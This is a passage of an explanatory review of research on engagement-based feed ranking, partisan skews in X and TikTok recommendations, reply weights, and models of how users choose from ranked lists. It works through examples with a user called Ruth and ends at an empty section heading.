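Content can also hold people longer by giving them less at a time. If Ruth wants to learn how to replace an accordion reed, five good videos worth 3 each give her a net gain of 10. A padded series of ten, worth 1.5 each, gives her a net gain of 5 and keeps her watching twice as long, even though none of her viewing is impulsive. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, when the most engaging content isn't the best for users, it is either more moreish or has a longer span and less value per item.

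Moreishness isn't always harmful, because a video that is hard to stop watching may also be better. Suppose the average value of an item rises steadily from 3 to 4 as moreishness goes from 0 to 1. Ruth's gain then rises from 10 to about 11.5 before it falls, and it reaches zero only when moreishness is about 0.94. If nothing on a platform is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, maximising engagement gives people close to the best feed they could have. Whether engagement is a good guide therefore depends on the content, and platforms can't observe these four quantities directly.

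The model assumes that Ruth's deliberate judgement is what she really wants, and that she can forecast how much a typical session is worth to her. The second assumption is optimistic. Someone who keeps underestimating how long she will stay could keep opening the app even though it leaves her worse off, and she would not suddenly leave in a way that alerted the platform.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) extends the model to people who try to train their own feeds. Ruth might refuse to open the football row, although she would enjoy it, so that the platform shows her fewer like it. She gives up some enjoyment now for a better feed later, which makes sense only if she cares enough about the future.

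### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

Milli and colleagues found a gap between what Twitter's ranking selected and what 806 users said they wanted, which is some of the best field evidence for such a conflict. In February 2023, a browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each participant, hiding them while it copied. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each participant followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order.

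Participants perceived more anger in the ranked tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets and 0.75 among political ones. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Political tweets from the ranked feed left people with a lower opinion of their political opponents. Readers felt angrier after reading the ranked tweets, but also slightly happier.

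Participants had chosen the accounts in the chronological feed, so that choice alone can't explain the extra anger. The comparison probably understates the ranking's influence, because over the years the ranking had also affected whom people followed and what authors wrote.

Participants disliked engagement ranking's selections only when the posts were political, and people may be especially likely to respond to political posts they would rather not see. These results therefore don't show that engagement ranking selects posts without regard to what people want.

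Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. People evidently say they want to see some hostility to their opponents.

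This feed was easier to build than a real one because the researchers already had everyone's answers, which a platform would have to predict. One platform reports a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers, according to Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. This means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers. But a platform has far more than twenty posts to choose from, and might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

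The sample also leaves out light users, since the study admitted only people who said they opened Twitter at least several times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Participants were younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more likely to be Democrats.

### What people would ideally read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment on the same conflict in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 people to rate 52 news articles twice, once for how much they actually wanted to read each one and once for how much they would ideally want to. The researchers then trained models to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from a person's responses to the other 42.

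In the main study, 6,488 new participants responded to the 42 articles, and each received one recommendation. One group got the article they were predicted to actually want most, another got the article they were predicted to ideally want most, and a control group got a random one. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal models chose different articles. If the three groups were equal in size, the models chose the same article for about four in ten of the people who received personalised recommendations.

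| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The ideal-preference model more often recommended personal finance tips, and the actual-preference model more often recommended an article about a paternity scandal. People enjoyed their actual-preference articles more, but they felt that their ideal-preference articles did them more good and said they would pay 19% more for the ideal recommendations.

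The experiment provides limited evidence about engagement ranking. The researchers measured "actual" preferences by asking participants, so they compared two kinds of stated preference. Neither model learned from ordinary browsing logs. Participants chose only between reading the recommended article and letting the researchers pick one at random, and everyone then had to read the recommended one. Some people may also have said that finance tips left them better off because that seemed the respectable answer.

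Willingness to use the service again, the result that matters most to a company, was also the least certain. The difference was 0.18 points after a single article, and the researchers did not test whether anyone came back. Both kinds of personalised recommendation did better than random ones on every measure, including how much better off people felt. Predicting what people actually want to read was therefore useful, even by their own later judgement.

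### The case for engagement

Engagement is abundant, and without it a platform would know almost nothing about most combinations of person and post.

Engagement ranking also keeps people coming back. Cunningham (2023) says in *Ranking by Engagement* that this is why platforms use it, and the public experiments support him. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. In a Twitter experiment that began in 2016, users with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Cunningham and colleagues collected these results in a paper based on a one-day workshop with 18 experts representing seven major platforms, several of which reported similar losses that lasted for months or years.

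Returning to an app is better evidence that people value it than staying on it, because in the two-system model people open the app deliberately. But Ruth would open it whether she gained 1 or 10. Retention shows that the app beats her alternatives, but it is little evidence of how much better the app could be. The experiments also tested complete ranking systems, which filter out spam and other poor content as well as predicting engagement. This may explain why Facebook's chronological feed showed people 70% more content from untrustworthy sources than the ranked one.

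It is harder to judge how well engagement resists manipulation. Years of viewing are harder to fake than a survey answer, because faking them takes a lot of time or a network of bots. A platform can also ignore suspicious reactions. For example, X counts a negative reaction in its ranking only if the person came across the post in the home feed, so a group that shares a link and reports the post together should have less effect. But publishers can also manipulate rankings with real reactions. Facebook found in 2019 that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of its most popular pages for American identity groups, mostly by reposting material that had already attracted high engagement.

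Survey answers have faults too. Workshop participants had often found that answers differed greatly depending on whether the question was if a post makes the respondent angry or if it would make people angry. Most people choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so YouTube once made "absolutely outstanding" the top answer to spread the responses out. A company can also try different wordings until the answers support a decision it has already made. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Controls such as "see less" also provide little evidence of what users want, because few people use them.

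### When short tests mislead

The strongest evidence against relying on engagement comes from platforms' long-running experiments. When YouTube ranked trashy and sensational videos lower, people were watching 0.5% less by the third week, but by the third month they were watching more than a comparison group. Facebook instead removed some of its quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, those users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

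Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. YouTube's change still looked harmful after three weeks, so a company running a test of the usual length would probably have rejected it, even though people eventually responded well by the company's own measure of engagement.

Platforms also adjust the weights when they think an action is a misleading sign of what users want. In 2021, Facebook stopped promoting political posts based on predicted comments and shares, and two other platforms at the workshop said they ranked political and health content differently from other content. Under a rule like Facebook's, the post about bus drivers' pay would lose the points for Ruth's furious reply if the platform classed the post as political.

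Workshop participants generally thought that actions requiring effort or intent, such as writing a longer comment or bookmarking a post, improved retention more than passive ones. X does weight a reply much more heavily than a like, but Mick reports that it gives bookmarks no weight.

No agreed method exists for finding the weights that would bring the most people back. Experiments can test only a few combinations of weights, because each needs many users and a long time. Past data cover far more combinations, but they do not separate the effect of an action from the kind of person who takes it. For example, people who comment a lot may return every day because they are keen users, whatever the platform shows them.

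## When the same action means different things in different groups

X gives a predicted reply the same weight for every viewer. This makes sense only if a reply is equally good evidence that the viewer wanted to see the post, whoever the viewer is. But some people mostly reply to friends, while others mostly reply to posts that annoy them.

Suppose Ruth and her brother Colin like the same posts and reply equally often. Colin replies to people he agrees with. Ruth replies to people who are wrong about buses. With X's August 2026 weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, their posts score as follows:

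| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, post she agrees with | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.075 |
| Ruth, post she disagrees with | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.155 |
| Colin, post he agrees with | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.200 |
| Colin, post he disagrees with | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.030 |

Colin's feed fills up with posts from allies and Ruth's with posts from opponents, even if every prediction in the table is correct. If a reply had a weight below 1.8, the post Ruth agrees with would come first in her feed. The order of Colin's feed is the same at any positive weight, so lowering the weight would not make his feed worse.

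Viewing time can also mean different things in different groups. Someone reading in a second language may spend twice as long on every post. If X gives each second the same weight, viewing time then counts for twice as much relative to likes in her feed, which ranks wordy posts higher.

If such habits differ between groups, giving an action the same weight for everyone can give one group a worse feed than another. Most of the evidence on this concerns American political parties.

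### The values X promoted

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared what X promoted with what its users said they valued. They recruited 715 active American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants answered questions about 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. A browser extension collected their "For You" and "Following" feeds, the latter containing posts from accounts they follow.

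A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that each post expressed. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how those values related to X's promotion of posts from followed accounts into the For You feed. They compared only posts from followed accounts, so the result doesn't depend on which posts X added from accounts the user didn't follow. Before running the regression, they compressed the 19 value scores into four combined dimensions, which kept 90% of the variation, and afterwards they calculated a coefficient for each value.

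X promoted posts expressing "conservation" values, which include tradition, security and obeying rules. It demoted posts expressing "self-transcendence" values, which cover caring for other people and for nature. The coefficient for conservation was 0.133, much larger than for any other cluster. The coefficients were 0.034 for openness to change, −0.036 for self-enhancement and −0.054 for self-transcendence.

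To find out whose values these were, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here is how it would work for Ruth with five of the values and the study's real coefficients:

| Value | Ruth's ranking | Coefficient | Rank by promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1 | −0.012 | 5 |
| Societal security | 2 | 0.021 | 2 |
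| Tradition | 3 | 0.017 | 3 |
| Rule conformity | 4 | 0.023 | 1 |
| Preserving nature | 5 | −0.003 | 4 |

If $d$ is the difference between the two ranks of a value and $n$ is the number of values, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 26}{5\times 24} = -0.3$$

Ruth's correlation is negative mainly because X demotes caring, the value she ranks first.

The average correlation between participants' own values and those in posts from accounts they followed was 0.302, with no difference between the parties. The average correlation between participants' own values and the values X amplified was −0.150. So people had chosen accounts whose posts broadly matched their values, and X's ranking tended to favour the posts that matched them less well.

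| Correlation with people's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a replication | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values people thought X amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The gap between the parties appeared again in the preregistered replication, but the negative result for Republicans did not, so X's ranking may have been roughly neutral for them. Members of both parties thought the feed was closer to their values than it was.

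The gap could arise even if X treated Democrats and Republicans the same. The study appears to compare everyone with one set of coefficients, estimated across all participants. If so, a ranking that promoted tradition and security equally to everyone would produce the same gap, provided Republicans valued those values more. The narrow confidence interval around the overall average (−0.169 to −0.132) would also understate the uncertainty, because any error in the shared coefficients affects every participant's score.

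### Replies and the proposed loop

The lower half of the table suggests why X might promote posts that don't match people's values. People in both parties tended to like and repost posts that matched their values. Replying was much less closely related to their values, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative.

Epstein and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which a Democrat sees a post expressing values they reject and replies to object. X's model learns that this person replies to such posts. The ranking formula gives predicted replies a large weight, up to 27 times that of a like in the code Twitter published in 2023, so X shows the person more of these posts, and they reply to some of those too.

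The researchers also found that, among posts from accounts that participants followed, the values associated with high totals of likes, reposts and replies were closer to Republicans' values than to Democrats'. Republicans may therefore see more posts they agree with and have less to argue about, which would weaken the loop for them.

The study is observational, so it can't show that replies caused the amplification. The data on personal reactions are also limited to 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people over 24 hours. Only 6.8% were replies. If that share refers to the same 961 reactions, users from both parties wrote about 65 replies in total, which is very little data for estimating how replying relates to 19 values. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism needs a causal test with more data. X could run one by lowering the reply weight for a random half of its users and checking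 whether the amplified values moved closer to what Democrats say they value.

Some accounts of the study overstate its results. *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford's HAI institute, which helped fund the study, says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The study found this only for replies, and on average only among Democrats. News reports described the promoted posts as "ragebait", but the researchers measured the values in posts, not whether the posts made anyone angry. Milli and colleagues did measure anger on Twitter, and found more of it in the ranked feed.

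### X's response

X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment, and Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) reported no formal response. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, posted that the finding was "no longer true". According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier said that the reply predictor had contributed most to ragebait, and that X had known angry replies were causing people to see more of it. In July 2026, X therefore gave predicted replies to friends' posts a "15x boost", which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

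Bier's account supports an important step in the proposed loop, though Bier doesn't mention political parties. The claimed improvement is harder to assess because Bier gave no data. In the August code, the bonus of 15 for people who follow each other makes the reply weight four times as large, not fifteen. This helps friends' posts outrank strangers' posts, but an angry reply to a stranger still counts as much as before. The change may also do less about the pattern Epstein and colleagues found, because they found it among posts from accounts people already followed.

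X has made many other changes since 2024. In January 2026, it released the code for a new ranking system based on the same kind of transformer as its Grok language model (PPC Land, *x exposes algorithm secrets*). By August, a reply had ten times the weight of a like, down from 27 times in the 2023 code. The study therefore describes a system that X has replaced, and it is unknown whether the gap between the parties remains.

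### Accounts that could not reply

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) studied X with 1,120 accounts they controlled. The accounts ran from 5 November 2024, the day of the presidential election, to 28 November. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, chose how each account reacted to each post while playing one of 14 invented people. The researchers based these people's backgrounds and politics on census data and Pew survey research. Every account browsed both the For You and Following feeds, and the researchers compared how often each kind of post appeared in the two.

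| Type of post | Change for left-leaning accounts | Change for right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |
| Polarising | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Right-leaning | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |

Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the Following feed across all accounts. An 80% rise from that level would bring them to about 7%. The percentage changes don't show which side saw more toxic posts overall, because each is relative to that side's own Following feed.

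The accounts could like a post, follow its author, open its replies or ignore it, but they could not write replies, so arguing in replies can't explain why the left-leaning accounts got more toxic posts. But X's model pools everyone's behaviour, so if real Democrats often reply to toxic posts, it may predict that a new account resembling theirs will too. Opening the replies may also have given X a similar but weaker signal.

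The result for right-leaning posts is easier to explain without the loop. X amplified them by about the same amount for users on both sides, which could happen if the reactions in its training data leaned to the right. The problem would then be whose actions were recorded, and it could arise even if a reply meant the same thing in both parties. An earlier experiment also suggests a general tilt to the right. In 2023, researchers assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) reports that moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made their opinions more conservative.

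The 1,120 accounts shared only 14 personalities, so the comparison between left and right depends on how GPT-4o simulated a few personalities on each side. The accounts were also new, and X may treat established users differently.

### Who replies across party lines

*F\*\*\* You Biden* (Singh, Mondal and Menczer, 2026) found that Republicans did more of the arguing than Democrats, the opposite of what we would expect if Democrats' confrontational replies explained the gap between the parties. The study covered 2.4 million direct replies to political posts on X between May and November 2024, and used a language model to classify the posts and the people replying by party.

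| | Replies to Democratic posts | Replies to Republican posts | Share across party lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Republican-leaning accounts | 756,671 | 410,780 | 65% |
| From Democratic-leaning accounts | 257,773 | 205,607 | 44% |

About 270,000 Republican-leaning accounts replied to Democratic posts, while 74,000 Democratic-leaning accounts replied to Republican posts, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. A larger number of Republicans in the data could explain that ratio, but not the difference in the last column. Part of that difference may come from which posts were available to reply to, since Democratic posts received 62% of all replies to partisan posts.

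Cross-party replies were similarly hostile from both sides. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the median Democratic reply to a Republican post scored 0.26 and the median Republican reply to a Democratic post scored 0.24, while replies within each party scored about 0.16. So a cross-party reply seems to mean much the same thing from either side, but such replies make up a larger share of Republicans' replies. If the loop worked only through cross-party arguments, it should have affected Republicans more.

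This weakens the proposed explanation but doesn't refute it. Singh and colleagues counted replies to the other party, while Epstein and colleagues looked at replies to posts expressing values that the person rates low. The two can differ, since a Democrat might object to another Democrat's appeal to tradition, and a Republican who cares a great deal about public safety might attack a Democrat's post about crime. The reply data also include only posts and replies containing political keywords, and we can't tell from them whether Republicans sought out Democratic posts or X put those posts in front of them.

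Epstein told 404 Media that the cause of the partisan difference was still unclear. It could be that X has more right-wing content, that Democrats react more to posts they disagree with, or something else about how partisans respond.

### The same viewing, different feeds on TikTok

In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) found a partisan gap between TikTok accounts they had programmed to behave the same way. They ran 323 week-long tests in New York, Texas and Georgia over 27 weeks before and just after the 2024 election. Most of the accounts first watched up to 400 videos supporting one party, then watched whatever TikTok recommended.

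Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content supporting their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than the Republican accounts did, and most of that difference came from videos attacking the other party. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of the partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of those shown to Republican accounts.

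An earlier version of the study, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), tested whether the videos' popularity could explain the skew by simulating 48 feeds that chose videos by likes, comments, shares, follower counts and similar measures. None came close to the observed skew, and most measures favoured Democratic videos. The researchers also checked whether Democrats commented more on the other side's videos than Republicans did, which might have led TikTok to recommend more of those videos to Democrats. Opponents wrote 10.3% of the comments on Republican videos and 13.4% of those on Democratic videos, a difference that was not statistically significant.

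These checks make an explanation based on visible engagement unlikely, but TikTok can also use reactions that outsiders can't see. The most important is probably how long real people watch. If people who like Democratic videos tend to watch attacks on Democrats to the end, perhaps in disbelief, TikTok could apply that pattern to the test accounts. Ibrahim and colleagues estimated that an unseen measure would have to favour Republican videos 9.4 times as strongly as likes, comments, plays and shares together did, which they consider implausible. But the estimate assumes that the unseen measure works like the visible ones, and viewing time might not.

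The training videos may also have sent TikTok different signals. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators. Watching a senator's video to the end may suggest a general interest in politics, whereas watching a partisan influencer's may suggest a wish for more from the same side. TikTok could then show the Democratic accounts a wider range of political videos without favouring either party. The study can't distinguish this explanation from a rule inside TikTok, a difference in the supply of videos, or viewing patterns learned from real users.

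### Beyond American parties

Evidence about other countries and groups is thin. Singh and colleagues cite an analysis of nine countries by Max Falkenberg and others, which found that political exchanges between opposing groups were consistently more toxic than exchanges within groups, but that neither left nor right was consistently more toxic. Any difference between American groups in what replies mean may therefore not hold elsewhere.

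For *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*, Prama, Bagchi and colleagues (2025) created two X accounts that followed the same 64 politicians, with similar numbers from each of eight parties. For four weeks in January 2025, they compared each party's share of politicians' posts with its share of politicians' appearances in the For You feed. The far-right AfD wrote 15.2% of the posts and had 37.9% of the appearances. The left-wing populist BSW wrote 1.4% of the posts and had 10.6% of the appearances. The centre-left SPD, which led the government, wrote 12.5% of the posts and had 1% of the appearances.

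The AfD's posts received more likes and reposts on average than other parties' posts, which could explain part of its advantage in the feed. *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that populist and right-wing posts attract a disproportionate share of reactions through emotional language and insults, and that a model trained on reactions learns to promote them even without an explicit political rule. But posts from the AfD, the BSW and the Bavarian CSU appeared more often than their engagement predicted. The statistical model behind that comparison explained only 7% of the variation in appearances, so it left out much of what determined the feed.

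The German study shows which parties X promoted to two nearly identical accounts. The accounts didn't represent different kinds of voter, so the study can't show whether a like or reply means something different to an AfD voter than to a Green voter.

Morosini and colleagues tested the effects of age, gender and location by giving accounts with the same personality and behavioural instructions different birth dates, names or locations. On average these changes made little difference. Accounts with an older stated age got slightly more toxic posts and accounts in more urban states got slightly fewer polarising ones, but neither result survived a correction for the number of comparisons. Of 252 effects for particular personalities, 26 were statistically significant, when about 13 would be expected by chance. These effects went in different directions, and the researchers treat them as exploratory.

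This design tests whether X treats two people differently when they act alike. To learn whether the same action means different things in different age groups, researchers would have to ask people of different ages what they wanted from the posts they reacted to, and none of these studies did. The TikTok accounts all had stated ages between 22 and 24, and the analysis covered only videos with English transcripts, so the results don't cover older viewers or Spanish-language feeds.

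## Whether one model of how people choose fits everyone

Even if a reply meant the same thing to everyone, people could still differ in how they choose. Ruth might read every title on the screen before she picks a video, while Colin plays whatever is at the top. Recommender systems and the simulations researchers use to study them often ignore such differences. They commonly assume that a person's tastes stay the same from hour to hour, and that everyone gives the same attention to a given position in a list, wants the same amount of novelty, and picks by the same rule.

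Food delivery is a clear example of tastes that aren't stable. *Pre-train and Fine-tune* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a large food-ordering platform whose customers behave so differently at breakfast and at dinner that a model trained on data from all hours has trouble tracking the change.

The assumption about attention matters because platforms use it to correct their logs. In the earlier example, Ruth looked at the sixth post 20% of the time, so dividing her click rate there by 0.2 showed how much she liked the post. Suppose Colin scrolls further and looks at the sixth post 60% of the time. If he clicks 20% of the time when he looks, his logged click rate is 12%. A platform that divides this by Ruth's 0.2 will estimate that he clicks 60% of the time when he looks, three times the true figure. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018),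 which is about search results, proposes letting the chance of looking depend on the context as well as the position.

### One choice under three rules

The most common choice model is the *multinomial logit*. It gives each item a utility $V_i$, adds random noise, and assumes that the person takes the item with the highest total. If the noise follows a particular skewed curve, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of choosing item $i$ is

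$$P(i)=\frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

A *rank-based* rule ignores utility and uses only the item's position in the list, $r_i$:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{-\alpha r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\alpha r_j}}$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes people stick more closely to the top.

Suppose the app shows Ruth the football row, then the bellows video, then a notice about road closures. Her utilities for them are 1, 3 and 2. Under the logit, she chooses the bellows video with probability $e^3/(e^1+e^3+e^2)$ = 20.1/30.2, or 66.5%. Under the rank-based rule with $\alpha$ = 1.4, she chooses the football row with probability 0.247/0.322, or 76.5%, because it comes first.

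| | Position | Utility | Multinomial logit | Rank-based | Exponomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football row | 1 | 1 | 9.0% | 76.5% | 5.3% |
| Bellows repair | 2 | 3 | 66.5% | 18.9% | 70.2% |
| Road closures | 3 | 2 | 24.5% | 4.7% | 24.5% |

The last column extends the earlier example from Krause and Oosterhuis with the *exponomial* model, which assumes a different noise distribution from the logit. Without the road closures, Ruth picks the bellows video 88.1% of the time under both models. Adding the road closures takes a larger share from the weakest option under the exponomial model than under the logit.

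The logit keeps the ratio between any two items' chances of being chosen fixed, whatever else is on the screen. This can produce silly predictions. If the app offered Ruth the football row and two nearly identical bellows videos instead of one, the logit would cut the football row's chance from 11.9% to 6.3%, although the second video gives her no new reason to avoid football.

The rules can also be hard to tell apart. If the app had listed the three items in Ruth's own order of preference, a rank-based rule with $\alpha$ = 1 would have given exactly the same percentages as the logit. The better a platform's ranking already is, the harder it is to tell from its log whether people follow their tastes or the list.

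### Fourteen rules and 2,461 film watchers

Researchers who simulate users, for example to study whether feedback loops make people more alike, need a rule for how those users choose. Most studies apply one rule to everybody, though some newer simulations have language models play the users instead. In *From Monolith to Mosaic*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) checked how well a single rule works against the real histories of 2,461 MovieLens users who rated films throughout 2008, 2009 and 2010.

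The simulation started in January 2009 and ran for 24 months of 30 days each. Each month, a recommender offered every user ten films, a choice rule picked some of them, and the recommender retrained on the result. The researchers repeated this with five recommenders and 14 choice rules, 11 of which depended on a film's position in the list.

They compared the simulated histories with the real ones by genre and by film. The genre match is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two genre mixes, so identical mixes score 1. The film match is the share of months in which the rule picked at least one film that the person chose that month.

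With a recommender that suggests films similar to the user's past ones, the rank-based rule with $\alpha$ = 1.4 gave the best genre match for more users than any other rule, but for only 25.8% of them. That figure may overstate how much people differ, because five of the 14 rules were the same rank-based formula with different values of $\alpha$. Together, those five were best for 54% of users.

The rules also picked different numbers of films, which could explain much of the result. One of the recommenders suggested films at random, so the order of its lists was arbitrary. Rules based on position should have performed equally well on those lists if they had picked the same number of films, but their performance differed. The numbers of picks below assume that each formula gives a film's separate chance of selection.

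| Rule | Films picked per month | Genre match, random recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| $e^{-1.4r}$ | 0.3 | 0.864 |
| $e^{-r}$ | 0.6 | 0.858 |
| $e^{-0.6r}$ | 1.2 | 0.849 |
| Top two films | 2 | 0.840 |
| $0.75/\log_2(r+1)$ | 3.4 | 0.829 |

Rules that added fewer random films had a better genre match, presumably because the starting history already reflected the person's tastes. A rule can therefore score well by adding very little to the history. The rule in the bottom row was the worst for 43% of users with the similar-films recommender, yet it had the best average film match, as expected for a rule with more chances to match a film. Ungruh and colleagues acknowledge that the number of picks affects their measures. The 25.8% may partly reflect differences in how much people watch rather than how they choose.

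The researchers then gave each user the rule that had fitted that user best with the similar-films recommender, and ran the simulation again with the other four recommenders.

| Recommender | Genre match: best shared rule | Genre match: own rule | Film match: best shared rule | Film match: own rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP3β, which follows links between users and films | 0.873 | 0.878 | 0.038 | 0.021 |
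| EASEr, a linear model | 0.873 | 0.875 | 0.042 | 0.026 |
| Most popular films | 0.868 | 0.870 | 0.037 | 0.027 |
| Random films | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

Individual rules improved the genre match slightly with three of the recommenders, but the best shared rule gave a better film match every time. All the film matches were poor. A score of 0.021 means that the simulation got at least one film right in about one month in 48.

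Even the small genre gain may be inflated, because the researchers chose and scored each person's rule on the same two years of viewing. With 14 rules to choose from, one will often fit a person partly by luck. Switching to another recommender doesn't remove that luck, because the results are still compared with the same viewing. Choosing the rules on 2009 and scoring them on 2010 would have been a fairer test.

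### Learning the rule from data

Krause and Oosterhuis learn the choice rule from data instead of picking one in advance. Their method builds the shape of the noise from a few S-shaped curves and adjusts it, together with the user and item embeddings, to best predict the logged choices. They tested it on 500 simulated users who each made at most 500 choices from sets of four items.

When these users followed a rule with exponomial noise, a model based on the logit predicted their choice probabilities with an error of 1.49 (by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction). The learned rule had an error of 0.46, and a model based on the correct rule had an error of 0.35. When the users followed a rule that matched no standard formula, the learned rule had the lowest error, 0.34, compared with 1.11 for the logit.

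But all three models put the items in nearly the right order, with NDCG scores of at least 0.996. Using the wrong rule might therefore do little harm if a platform only sorts by one predicted choice, though the size of the probabilities matters more if it uses a weighted sum of several.

The ranking also gets worse when some items appear beside more popular alternatives than others do. In one run, 25 items appeared only beside popular alternatives, and in another, only beside unpopular ones. With exponomial noise, these items' positions under the logit model differed by an average of 6.4 places between the runs, although the users' tastes were the same. Under the learned rule, the average difference was 1.6 places.

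This method avoids having to guess the rule people use to choose, but it still assumes that all users share one. It also needs a record of what was on each screen, and the researchers have tested it only on simulated choices. Few real people leave a record of close to 500 choices, so learning a separate rule for each person would be much harder.

### How much novelty people tolerate

Platforms sometimes add unfamiliar items to people's lists, for instance to give lesser-known artists a chance, and they typically set the amount once for everybody. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, argue that people have different limits. They call user $u$ *saturated* at exploration level $E$ if more exploration no longer raises that user's expected utility $U_u$:

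$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[U_u\mid E_u=E]}{\partial E}\le 0$$

In the experiments on MovieLens and Last.fm logs, exploration mostly means how evenly the recommendations are spread over types of content, and utility mostly means whether the list contained the item the person chose next. Recommendations were sorted into bands from least to most varied, and a user was counted as saturated at the first band where utility did not rise.

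On Last.fm, the hit rate of a matrix-factorisation model fell steadily as variety increased. On MovieLens, the curves for most models were fairly flat. In both datasets, people differed widely in where they reached saturation, and on MovieLens those with short histories reached it sooner.

This measure would find early saturation among people with short histories even if everyone tolerated novelty equally. Suppose 5% of recommendations are hits at every level of variety. If a person has two recommendations in each band, the second band will have no more hits than the first about 91% of the time, usually because neither has any, and the person will immediately count as saturated. With 200 recommendations in each band, this would happen about 55% of the time. It is still plausible that newcomers want some familiar things before they try strange ones.

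As in other offline tests, a new item that someone would have loved but never came across counts as a miss. Ayiku and colleagues also compared lists that happened to be more or less varied, rather than varying the amount of novelty themselves, so the lists may have differed in other ways.

### The case for a single model

A shared model can treat people differently. If Colin always plays the top item and Ruth searches through the list, their histories will show this if the platform records each item's position. A flexible model that takes the history as an input can then learn to predict their choices differently, without anyone writing a rule for either. Sharing a model also lets small groups benefit from everyone else's data.

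When Netflix expanded into 130 more countries in 2016, it grouped viewers by taste across the whole world. Morris (2016) quoted Todd Yellin, a Netflix vice-president, in Fortune: "Geography, age, and gender? We put that in the garbage heap." Netflix's *A Global Approach to Recommendations* gives the example of a community of anime fans. Japan had more of them than any other country, but fewer than 10% of the community lived there, so data from any one country would have missed most of the people whose viewing was useful.

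In *Cross-Country Code-Mixing for Generative Recommendation*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained one model for a shopping platform that operates in six countries, the largest of which has about ten times as much data as the smallest. In a tenth of the training examples, they replaced a tenth of the items in the shopper's history with similar items from other countries. Each replacement also had to match the original in popularity, audience and how expensive it was for its own country.

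In the smallest country, the share of cases where the next item was among 100 recommendations was 7.0% higher than with the best competing method, compared with 2.7% higher in the largest. In a live test, orders rose by 2.64%. The strongest competing methods also used one model for all countries, so these results support sharing more data within such a model, but they don't show how separate national models would have done.

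### Differences a shared model can miss

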